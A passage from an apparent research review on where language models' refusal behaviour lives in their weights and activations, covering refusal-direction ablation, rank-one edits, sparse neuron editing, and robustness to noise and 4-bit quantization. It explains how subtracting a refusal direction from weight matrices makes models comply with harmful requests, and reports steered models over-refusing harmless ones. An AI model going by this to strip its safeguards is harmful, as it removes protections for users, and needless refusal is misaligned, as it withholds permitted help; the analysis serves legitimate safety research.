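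Other researchers have used localization to add safety. Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) look for neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, then calculate a change to the weights feeding those neurons. The change makes a harmful request in Bengali, for example, produce activations closer to those it produces in English. The calculation penalizes any effect on harmless requests and needs no further training.

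They tested the edit on 313 harmful requests per language. In Qwen2.5 3B, unsafe answers fell from 64 to 4 in Chinese, from 81 to 15 in Japanese and from 157 to 112 in Bengali. Accuracy on multilingual math problems stayed at about 31%, and accuracy on general knowledge fell from 47.2% to 44.9%. But in two Llama models, unsafe answers in Hebrew rose slightly, from 109 to 115 and from 39 to 46.

Changing a small, chosen set of neurons can improve refusal, but that particular set isn't always necessary. In Llama 3.2 1B, Liang and colleagues' edit reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 28.3% to 17.5%. When they edited neurons chosen by a different search method instead, the share fell further, to 14.9%. The safety neurons they found for low-resource languages also overlapped only weakly with those for English and with one another.

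*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), describes two related methods. One transplants whole layers from a safer model, and the other, Soteria, adjusts attention heads. Both made models safer in low-resource languages. Soteria and sparse weight editing change entirely different weights, because attention heads and the neurons that Liang's team edited are separate parts of a layer. Evidently, refusal can be strengthened by changing different sets of weights, and the deletion experiments suggest that it can be removed that way too.

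### How far safety and ability share weights

All the overlaps in the table fell once Li and colleagues removed the weights that also serve general ability. Removing weights from every result lowers the IoU only if it removes a larger share of the core than of the union. With SNIP on the smaller Llama 2 model, removing the top 2% of general-ability weights lowered the IoU from 0.29 to 0.18, so at least 38% of the core must have been among those weights, compared with 2% by chance. The same calculation gives at least two-thirds for SafeNeuron, although its cutoffs are loose enough that chance alone would produce a sizable overlap. The weights that every search finds are thus disproportionately ones that the model also uses for ordinary tasks.

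Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separation between safety and ability in directions of weight change instead of individual weights. A subspace is the set of all changes one can make by combining given directions. If safety had its own subspace, developers could block changes within it and leave a model free to learn everything else.

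The team used five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version, then ranked the directions in this difference by their share of the total change. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only the part of each resulting weight change that lay along the top alignment directions, and compared this with keeping the part along the same number of random directions.

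The alignment directions held no more of the weight change from harmful training than random directions did, but the part they held had a larger effect. In Llama 2 7B, harmful training raised the average harmfulness of answers from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the change in the top quarter of alignment directions produced 36% of that increase (a score of 2.34), while keeping the part in a random quarter produced 10% (1.91). The table shows these shares for all five models, along with the shares of the improvement in math.

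| Model | Harm, alignment directions | Harm, random directions | Math, alignment directions | Math, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 20% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 19% | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | 4% | 27% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 12% | 0% | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 10% | 40% | 30% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions reflect general learning, not safety, because they amplify harmful and useful learning alike. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the three larger models, the alignment directions had a bigger advantage for harm than for math, though with half of the directions kept, the difference is clear only in Llama 2. The last two columns are imprecise because the math gains were small and the published scores are rounded. Still, "alike" overstates the similarity, and the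 alignment directions may have some special connection to harm.

Another experiment compared the main directions of the weight changes from different kinds of training. Harmful training overlapped most with math training, in every layer of every model. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training and alignment should have overlapped the most, since they push safety in opposite directions. One reason for the overlap with math could be that harmful training and math training started from the same aligned model and used the same settings. But when the team did the safety training themselves, starting from the base model, the strongest overlap was between safety training and math.

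The team also compared activations for math problems and two collections of harmful text. The activations for the two harmful collections were not consistently more similar to each other than to those for the math problems.

These results are evidence against a large safety subspace in the biggest changes to the weights. They don't rule out a small one, such as the few components per matrix that Wei and colleagues removed to disable most refusal. Wei's team chose those components for their effect on refusal, while Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by the size of the change, and a small change can have a large effect. In their 2025 paper, Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusal in a particular model, but argue that it need not be specific to safety or survive further training.

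### What shared weights mean for random changes

When refusal and general ability share weights, a random change is less likely to damage refusal alone. Suppose that 38% of the core refusal weights also serve general ability. A change that hits one core weight at random has a 62% chance of missing the shared ones, but a change that hits ten has only a 0.62¹⁰, or 0.8%, chance. Most random changes to a network alter far more weights than that, so those that damage refusal should usually damage ability as well. A deliberate change can avoid the shared weights, as the subtraction by Wei and colleagues did.

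Even deliberate changes to safety weights are hard to make without reducing a model's other abilities. Behrouzi and colleagues strengthened refusal by training only the safety neurons they had found. Across ten models, compliance with disguised harmful requests fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, but average accuracy fell from 74.0% to 69.1% on a set of science questions and from 60.9% to 57.2% on a broad test of knowledge. Liang and colleagues' edit has two components that help protect ordinary behavior. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing one lowered accuracy on math problems from 18.4% to 11.0%, and removing the other lowered it to 0.1%, even though the edit still changed only weights that feed safety neurons.

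It is hard to say how much rarer damage to safety alone should be. The 38% refers to weights that matter when deleted, which may not be the weights most sensitive to noise. Behaviors that share weights can also have different margins, as the worm cells P3.p and P4.p do with the same signal. If refusal has less margin than reading or arithmetic, a random change that disturbs all three could still make refusal fail first.

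## Refusal as one direction in activation space

Searches for individual refusal weights find sets that only partly overlap, but searches for a refusal direction in a model's activations at first gave a simpler answer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later researchers have disputed how many such directions there are and what they represent.

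### Removing and adding the direction

The team averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. If activations had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 5) and (1, 5), the difference would be (2, 0), so the direction would involve only the first number. In a real model, the difference can involve all the thousands of numbers in an activation. The team computed many of these differences in each model and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests.

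Removing a direction *r* from an activation *x* means subtracting the part of *x* that lies along it:

*x*′ = *x* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*x*)

Here *r* has length 1, and *r*ᵀ*x* is the amount of *x* along *r*. With this component removed throughout the network, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer, and a separate classifier rated many of their answers unsafe. Adding the difference made models refuse far more of 100 harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

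On a harder set of 159 harmful requests, the harmful compliance rate depended heavily on whether the developers' standing instructions came before the request, as the table shows.

| Model | Unmodified, with instructions | Direction removed, with instructions | Direction removed, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
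| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama 2 results fit poorly with the claim in the paper's title. The largest Llama 2 model, run with its system prompt, still complied with only 4.4% of requests after the direction was removed from every layer, so its remaining refusals must depend on something else. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but Arditi and colleagues report that the prompt's wording alone doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two model families.

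General ability hardly changed. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics moved by at most 1.5 percentage points, whereas deleting 2.41% of the weights of Llama 2 7B had lowered its score by seven points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

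Arditi and colleagues also tested changes to the request itself. When they appended an adversarial suffix to 128 harmful requests in Qwen 1.8B, the activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length left it high. This contrast is what one would expect if the target were small, but they tried only one adversarial suffix on one model.

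### The same removal as a change to the weights

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers that all the layers share. A weight matrix *W* that writes to this shared activation turns its input into an addition to the list. To stop the matrix from ever writing along *r*, one subtracts the part of *W* that does so:

*W*′ = *W* − *r r*ᵀ*W*

Arditi and colleagues show that making this change in every matrix that writes to the shared activation is equivalent to removing *r* from the activations. The compliance rates above therefore also apply to models with altered weights.

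The subtracted matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. For example, if *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and the rows of *W* are (1, 2) and (3, 1), then *r*ᵀ*W* is (3, 2). Multiplying that row by 0.6 and by 0.8 gives the rows to subtract, (1.8, 1.2) and (2.4, 1.6). All four entries of *W* change, but its output changes only along *r*.

In Llama 2 7B, a full-size model, the matrices that write to the shared activation contain about 2.1 billion weights, nearly a third of the model. Removing the refusal direction can alter all of them, about ten times the 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues deleted, but it removes only one of the activation's 4,096 dimensions.

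The change is also small in total. If a matrix has no special relationship to *r*, each of the 4,096 perpendicular directions in its output accounts for an equal share of its squared size (the sum of its squared entries). Removing one direction therefore removes 1/4,096 of the squared size, or about 0.02%, and shifts a typical weight by about 1.6% of its size. Deleting 3% of the weights, if they are of typical size, removes 3% of the squared size, more than a hundred times as much. The matrices that produce refusal may write more along *r* than this estimate assumes, but the gap is so large that removing *r* should still be the smaller change.

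If someone adds random noise with the same spread to every entry of such a matrix, only 1/4,096 of the noise's squared size, on average, lies along *r*. To change the matrix along *r* as much as the removal does, the noise would need a total squared size 4,096 times that of the removal. That is about the squared size of *W* itself, and noise that large would leave little of the model working.

Noise resembles the removal even less than the figure of 1/4,096 suggests. The removal cancels a particular pattern, *r*ᵀ*W*, that specifies how much each input contributes along *r*. Noise along *r* has a random pattern, which is as likely to add to the existing one as to cancel it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the share of the noise that matches the exact change averages one part in 4,096², or about one in 17 million.

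These fractions describe how noise divides among directions. As in the toy networks, whether refusal withstands noise depends on how strong its signal is compared with the noise. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that in OLMo-3 7B the refusal direction lies in a part of the activation that ranks in the lowest tenth by variance. Noise spread evenly over all directions would therefore be large relative to the normal variation along this one, which makes refusal look more exposed than the 0.02% figure suggests.

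### How many directions there are

The difference of averages gives only one direction per model, so finding one that works doesn't rule out others. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find the direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization to look for other directions. They adjusted a direction until removing it stopped the model from refusing and adding it made the model refuse, while penalizing any effect of the removal on answers to harmless requests.

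The directions they found did less damage than the difference of averages. Across seven models, the drop in TruthfulQA scores was 40% smaller on average, so part of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw probably came from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then found cones of refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions with no negative coefficients. The cones had up to five dimensions, but directions sampled from higher-dimensional cones failed to remove refusal more often. Larger models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers. An activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-weight one.

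The directions in a cone may not be separate mechanisms. When the team removed one direction, a perpendicular direction also weakened in later layers, because each layer mixes the numbers it receives. They therefore searched for directions that stayed equally strong when they removed the others. They found several, each with less effect on refusal than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of these together ended refusal more often than removing the difference of averages did. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, although the team optimized all the directions toward the same sample answers, which they had generated using the original direction.

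Removing one direction from a cone was usually enough to disable refusal, so each additional direction is mostly another way for refusal to fail, not a backup that a change would also have to remove. The target is still small, because going from one dimension to five out of 4,096 raises the share of random noise that lands in them only from 0.02% to 0.12%, and only one in 32 directions in a five-dimensional space falls inside the cone.

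Refusals for reasons other than safety also challenge the single-direction account. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Some kinds concerned crime or hate speech, and others concerned incomplete questions, tasks that a text model can't perform, or questions that treated the model as a person. The team compared each pair of directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

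Adding almost any of the 11 directions still had the same effect. The team used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that each unmodified model refused exactly half of each group. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for both groups. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. One made the model stress that it wasn't human, while another produced short expressions of confusion.

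This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the team chose strengths that pushed refusal close to 100%, where differences in effectiveness are hard to see. In one exception, adding the direction for incomplete questions left Qwen 7B refusing 50% of harmful requests and 47% of harmless ones, about the same as before.

The results were different when the team removed each of the 11 directions from each of the three models and counted how many previously refused requests the model no longer refused. Only two of the 33 removals ended more than half of the refusals, and in Gemma none ended more than 14%. But removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal ended 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama 3 and 81% in Gemma. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a common core but also have features of their own. They found the same pattern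 when they broke the activations down into many narrower features.

Directions can act alike when added but not when removed, because only addition has a strength that can be adjusted. Suppose that all refusal depends on one shared direction, and that each of the 11 directions has a cosine of 0.5 with it. Pushing an activation along one of the 11 then moves it half as far along the shared direction as pushing along the shared direction itself, and doubling the strength makes up the difference. Removing a direction with cosine *c* takes away only *c*² of the signal along the shared direction, so removing one of the 11 leaves 75% of that signal. Removing a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically leave 99.98%.

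On this reading, the work of Joad and colleagues qualifies the one-direction claim. One direction still accounts for most refusal, but a deliberate change has to target it fairly precisely. However, intervening on the direction for general safety refusals, which they say most resembles the one that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024, ended only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen 7B. Arditi and colleagues had raised harmful compliance in the same model to over 70%. Joad and colleagues included requests that are refused for reasons unrelated to safety, which could account for part of the gap. But they also write that removing this direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with so low a figure.

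Results on newer models are also mixed. Reblitz-Richardson altered the weights of one layer to remove a single direction. The refusal rate fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. Arditi and colleagues had altered every layer, so Llama may have kept refusing because the change was smaller rather than because its refusal is harder to remove.

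GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers, is a clearer exception. The best single direction that kept its output coherent ended only 4% of refusals. Another appeared to end 88%, but only because the model stopped producing coherent text. All 13 models in the 2024 study were ordinary chat models, so the one-direction result may not carry over to models that reason at length.

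Even where one direction is enough, many parts of the network produce it. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head in OLMo-3 contributes to the refusal signal. The largest contributor accounted for 11.7% of the heads' combined effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Other components supplied 38% of the whole signal. Losing one head at random would therefore remove little of the signal, much as losing one weight would in the toy network, whose refusal score was a sum over a million weights.

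### Recognizing harm and declining

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the two separately. They compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations at the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting markers later. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for refused harmful requests at the earlier point, but those for answered harmless requests by the later point. The model seems to encode whether the request is harmful at the first point and whether it will refuse by the second.

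Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these two points. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the directions is only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request's activations makes a model refuse the request. To distinguish their effects, the team asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The team concludes that the refusal direction doesn't alter the model's judgment of harm.

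The test is weaker than it seems, because "No" is a refusal word. Pushing the model toward refusal words would keep its answer at "No" however it interpreted the request. For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction even changed the correct "Certainly" to "No". A reader of the forum post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that a model that answers "No" has answered the question, not declined it. The researchers agreed that the direction may work by prompting refusal words, and said they don't know whether models have a deeper concept of declining. The harmfulness result doesn't have this problem, since "Certainly" is not a refusal word.

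If a model refuses by first recognizing harm and then responding to it, one direction can control the second step without being the whole mechanism. A weight change could then end refusal by damaging either step. The weights that Orgad and colleagues deleted from Qwen2.5 14B seem to have served recognition too. By contrast, when Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the internal signal of harm barely changed, which suggests that recognition is harder to damage than the response, at least with that kind of training. *HARC* (2026) builds on the directions for the two steps with safety training that couples them.

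The harmfulness directions also varied more across risk categories than the refusal directions did. This can be consistent with the 11 distinct directions that Joad and colleagues found, because Zhao's team compared categories of harm, while Joad's team included refusals unrelated to harm. The safety-related directions in Joad's comparison formed a cluster.

How far refusal can be separated from other judgments also depends on the model. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, accuracy on 48 moral questions stayed within the range of random controls. In Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. Removing the refusal direction at half strength lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points before the refusal rate changed. The refusal direction in Llama 3.1 is therefore pleiotropic,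 meaning that it affects moral judgment as well as refusal.

### Strengthening refusal with a rank-one change

A small target should allow small changes to improve a behavior as well as remove it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, tested this with a method they call rank-one safety injection, which needs no further training. They computed a safety direction as a difference of averages, then made a rank-one change to each matrix that writes to the shared activation, pushing the matrix's typical output toward refusal. Refusal of 550 harmful requests rose in all nine safety-trained models they tried, five of which appear in the table.

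| Model | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8% → 100.0% | 100.0% → 99.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% → 100.0% | 98.8% → 99.8% |

Disguised requests also became less effective. On one set of them, Qwen2.5 7B's rate of harmful compliance fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Average scores on six tests of general ability changed by less than half a point in most models.

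The smallest models refused harmless requests noticeably more often. Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that these models still gained more in refusals of harmful requests than they lost in answers to harmless ones. Qwen2.5 0.5B, for example, gained 8.9 points and lost 7.2. Since most chatbot users ask for harmless things, the wrong refusals caused by the change could still far outnumber the harmful answers it prevents.

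The team also applied the method to four models from the Dolphin series, whose developers had trained them to ignore safety. One model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 50.0% to 86.0%, and another's rose from 65.8% to 100%. However, the team had to give the models standing instructions to refuse harmful requests before it could find a usable direction. When it computed the direction without those instructions, three of the four models refused less often than before. A rank-one change of the same form can therefore increase or reduce refusal, depending on its direction. The model that reached 100% on plain requests still complied with 82.3% of one set of disguised requests.

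Small changes along the refusal direction can therefore move refusal either way, but a well-trained model's refusal rate can fall much further than it can rise. Llama 2 7B already refused 99.8% of the plain requests, so a push toward refusal could raise the rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, while a push away from it could lower the rate to nearly zero. If random changes pushed such a model equally hard in both directions, they would lower its average refusal rate whenever they were strong enough to affect refusals.

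## Adding random noise to every weight

Adding random noise to every weight is the most direct test of how large a target refusal is, because the noise is not chosen for its effect on refusal. In most models tested this way, small noise leaves refusal nearly intact and larger noise eliminates it. Rounding the weights to save memory also changes nearly every weight slightly, but sometimes affects refusal more than noise does.

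### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama 2. They drew a random number from a bell curve for every weight, then rescaled the numbers layer by layer:

new weights of a layer = old weights + α × (length of the layer's old weights) × (random direction of length 1)

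When α is 0.1, the norm of the noise in each layer is a tenth of the norm of the layer's weights, so a typical weight changes by about a tenth of its size. Without the rescaling, the same noise could overwhelm a layer with small weights and hardly affect one with large weights.

Peng and colleagues varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 and counted how many of 80 harmful requests each model carried out. All four models kept refusing within some distance of their original weights, then stopped refusing after a small further change in α. The researchers named this region of steady refusal the "safety basin". The basin was wider in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight one.

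Removing the refusal direction shifts a typical weight in the affected matrices by only about 1.6%, as much as noise with an α of 0.016. Llama 2 7B still refused to write a tutorial on computer viruses when noise along one random direction reached an α of 0.25, a change about sixteen times as large.

At an α of −0.25, the same distance in the opposite direction, the model did start writing the tutorial, and it answered a simple arithmetic question correctly. At +0.25, it refused the tutorial but became confused about the arithmetic. Random noise can therefore end refusal and leave at least some ability in place, although the calculation for random deletion suggested that the two should decline together.

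Two replies are weak evidence, but the team also measured perplexity, a measure of a model's error in predicting text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Llama 2's perplexity stayed low until α passed about 0.4 in either direction, even where the compliance rate was already high. A model can write fluently and still fail at most tasks, but over a range of noise levels Llama 2 writes fluently and no longer refuses. That would make sense if refusal depends on a faint signal, as Reblitz-Richardson's measurements in OLMo-3 suggest.

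The height of the curve outside the basin is less informative, because the team counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, including the gibberish that Llama 2 produced at an α of 0.5. This keyword check also wrongly counted replies as refusals when the untuned base version of Llama 2 repeated the safety instructions in its prompt. The basin does not seem to be an artifact of the check, because the team found the same shape with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and with another set of requests.

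The test could also have missed small changes. A model that refuses all 80 requests could still have a true compliance rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. The team sampled about 20 values of α along each direction, roughly 0.05 apart, so an edge that looks abrupt could be a gradual change over a range of about 0.05.

### A score for the basin

To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE:

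VISAGE = average of (100 − compliance rate in percent), over values of α between −0.5 and 0.5 where the compliance rate is below 100%

Over three random directions, Llama 2 7B averaged 85.3, and Vicuna 7B averaged 73.3 in one table and 77.4 in another.

Because the formula leaves out points where refusal has failed completely, it measures the basin's depth and largely ignores its width. A model that refuses everything up to an α of 0.1 and nothing beyond would score 100, and so would one that refuses everything up to 0.4. Width is more useful for estimating target size because it determines how much noise refusal can withstand. The team acknowledges that the score is an average depth and suggests measuring width in future work.

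The same weights can present a much larger target under one prompt than under another. Removing the default system prompt lowered the score from 74.1 to 20.8 in an older version of Mistral 7B, but only from 85.3 to 80.7 in Llama 2 7B.

Peng and colleagues also propose that the score predicts how well refusal survives harmful fine-tuning. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of 520 requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. This order matches the prediction, but a four-point difference between two models is weak evidence.

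The team also claims that the basin is unique to safety. They tested noisy copies of Llama 2 on three subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the scores changed gradually instead of staying flat and then changing sharply. The abstract algebra score even peaked at an α of 0.2.

### Random and worst-case directions at the same size

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) found basins for other abilities too. The researchers tested refusal, general knowledge, mathematics and coding in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. They attribute their disagreement with Peng and colleagues to scoring. They argue that Peng and colleagues used the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, which change smoothly with the weights, while their own scoring depended on whether the written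 answer was right. When they scored Qwen2.5 7B by probability, its curve became smooth as well. A refusal test also has a yes-or-no outcome, so a flat region alone does not show that refusal is unusually robust.

Whether refusal fails before other abilities depends on the model. In the Llama and Qwen models, refusal withstood about as much noise as general knowledge did, and coding failed with less. In the Mistral model, refusal withstood much less noise than general knowledge. In three models that accept images, refusal also failed before the ability to read text in a picture. Evidently, refusal can share weights with general ability and still fail with less noise.

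Model size also affects the basin. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear basin, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

A few random directions can be enough to estimate what share of all directions leaves refusal unchanged, even in a space with 7 billion dimensions. The accuracy of the estimate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Each direction is like a coin toss with an unknown chance of success, and the Clopper–Pearson method turns a count of successes into limits on that chance. The lower limit is the chance of success at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur only 0.5% of the time. The upper limit is set the same way, using counts at least as low, for 99% confidence overall. If 51 random directions in a row left refusal unchanged, for example, the lower limit would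 be 90%, because 0.9⁵¹ is about 0.5%.

Chen and colleagues conclude from a sample of 100,000 that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5 7B's refusal score exactly unchanged when the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. When the standard deviation is 0.02, the lower limit falls to 65%. The test doesn't show how much refusal weakens in the remaining directions.

The figure of 0.01 is less certain than the percentage. The paper also gives 0.003 and 0.03 for closely related results, and in its table of raw scores the same model writes no working code at 0.006. Noise of 0.01 on 7 billion weights has a total length of about 837, nearly half the distance the team measured between Qwen2.5 7B and the separately trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B (1,821). But the team also reports that nine copies of Qwen2.5 7B with noise of 0.01 all refused a hacking request, and the quoted replies are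 fluent and differ in wording. The coding scores may be on a different scale.

Chen and colleagues then used the gradient of the loss to search for the weight change that raised the loss most, keeping it the same length as the random noise. In every model, every ability collapsed at the shortest distance they tested. This is strong evidence that random and chosen changes of equal size can have completely different effects.

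This result is weaker evidence about refusal in particular, because a direction that breaks the whole model doesn't have to affect anything specific to refusal. The refusal direction and the short fine-tuning on harmful requests that the team also tested are better examples of small changes that leave the rest of the model intact. Even the shortest step in the search was too long, so the search doesn't show how short the worst change could be.

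### What a basin guarantees against chosen changes

A wide basin does offer some protection against the worst direction, though very little. Chen and colleagues borrow a theorem from a technique called randomized smoothing, which researchers developed to protect image classifiers against tampered images. Let *p* be the average safety score, from 0 to 1, over many noisy copies of a model. Now change the original weights in any way, by a total length *d*, and add the same kind of noise again. The new average *p*′ satisfies

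*p*′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. If *p* is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28. A change of length σ lowers this to 0.28, which guarantees a score of at least 61%, while a change of length 2σ guarantees a score of at least 24%.

The theorem works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the original weights, and changing the model shifts the whole cloud. The old and new clouds are *d*/σ standard deviations apart along the direction of the shift and identical along every perpendicular direction. If *d* is much smaller than σ, the clouds almost coincide, so their average scores are nearly the same, even if an attacker chose the shift.

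The noise itself is far longer than the changes it protects against. With *n* weights, it has a length of about σ√*n*, which for 7 billion weights is about 84,000 times σ. At a σ of 0.003, for example, the noise has a length of 251, but the guarantee falls below 50% once a chosen change is longer than 0.004. The ratio is roughly √*n*, the same factor that makes a random direction overlap so little with any fixed one. (Chen and colleagues put the guaranteed distance at 0.01, which fits a σ of 0.03 better. At a σ of 0.003, the formula would guarantee a score of only 2% at that distance.)

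The theorem requires only that the score is bounded and that the noise is independent and equally strong on every weight, so it holds regardless of how the network works. But it concerns the average score over noisy copies, and developers normally release a single copy without noise. A chosen change could in principle stop that copy from refusing while most noisy versions of it still refuse. Chen and colleagues describe the guarantee as loose, and every fine-tuned model whose distance they list had moved further than the guarantee covers.

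### Noise and rounding in Llama 3

Other researchers describe refusal as fragile under the same kind of noise. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added noise to all the weights of Llama 3 8B and tested the model on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They also tested quantization, which means storing weights at lower precision. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values, usually on a scale that the software sets separately for each small group of weights. If the allowed values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.023 becomes 0.02, an error of 0.003. Quantized models need much less memory, and many people run them on laptops and phones.

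The table shows the results, with noise levels on the team's own scale. The last three columns give the compliance rate as measured by HarmBench's judge, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and a check for refusal phrases at the start of a reply.

| Change to Llama 3 8B | Perplexity | General accuracy | HarmBench judge | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
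| Noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Noise, level 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |

"Fragile" seems too strong a word for the noise results. At the highest noise level, perplexity more than doubled and general accuracy fell by eight points, but the model still refused or failed to carry out 83% of the requests, according to HarmBench's judge.

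Rounding is more worrying because it raised compliance to 21.0% with only a slight rise in perplexity, while noise at level 1 did more general damage and raised compliance to 14.7%. All three judges agree that rounding caused more compliance than noise at level 1, but two of them found more compliance with noise at level 2 than with rounding. Liu and colleagues' reported fractions suggest a test of about 300 requests. If so, the gap between 16.7% and 21.0% is only 13 requests, which could be due to chance.

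The effect of rounding also did not appear in the team's other model, Qwen2 7B. Rounding its weights to 4 bits lowered compliance slightly, from 29.7% to 27.7%, as scored by HarmBench's judge. Noise at level 2 lowered compliance to 24.9% on that judge's scores but raised it from 30.7% to 39.0% on Llama Guard's.

Measured compliance can depend heavily on the judge, as an extreme case shows. When the team rounded the activations to 4 bits as well, Qwen2's perplexity rose to over 3,000, so it could no longer produce meaningful text. Its compliance rate was then zero by HarmBench's judge, 72% by Llama Guard, and 100% by the check for refusal phrases.

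### Why rounding can do more harm than noise

The obvious control is to add random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, did this for two small models in which 4-bit rounding had changed compliance. Rounding had made Llama 3.2 3B more cautious. It carried out 34.8% of the disguised harmful requests, down from 45.0%, and also refused more harmless requests in the same style. Rounding had made Qwen2.5 3B less cautious, but only when the test supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, which the model then continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%.

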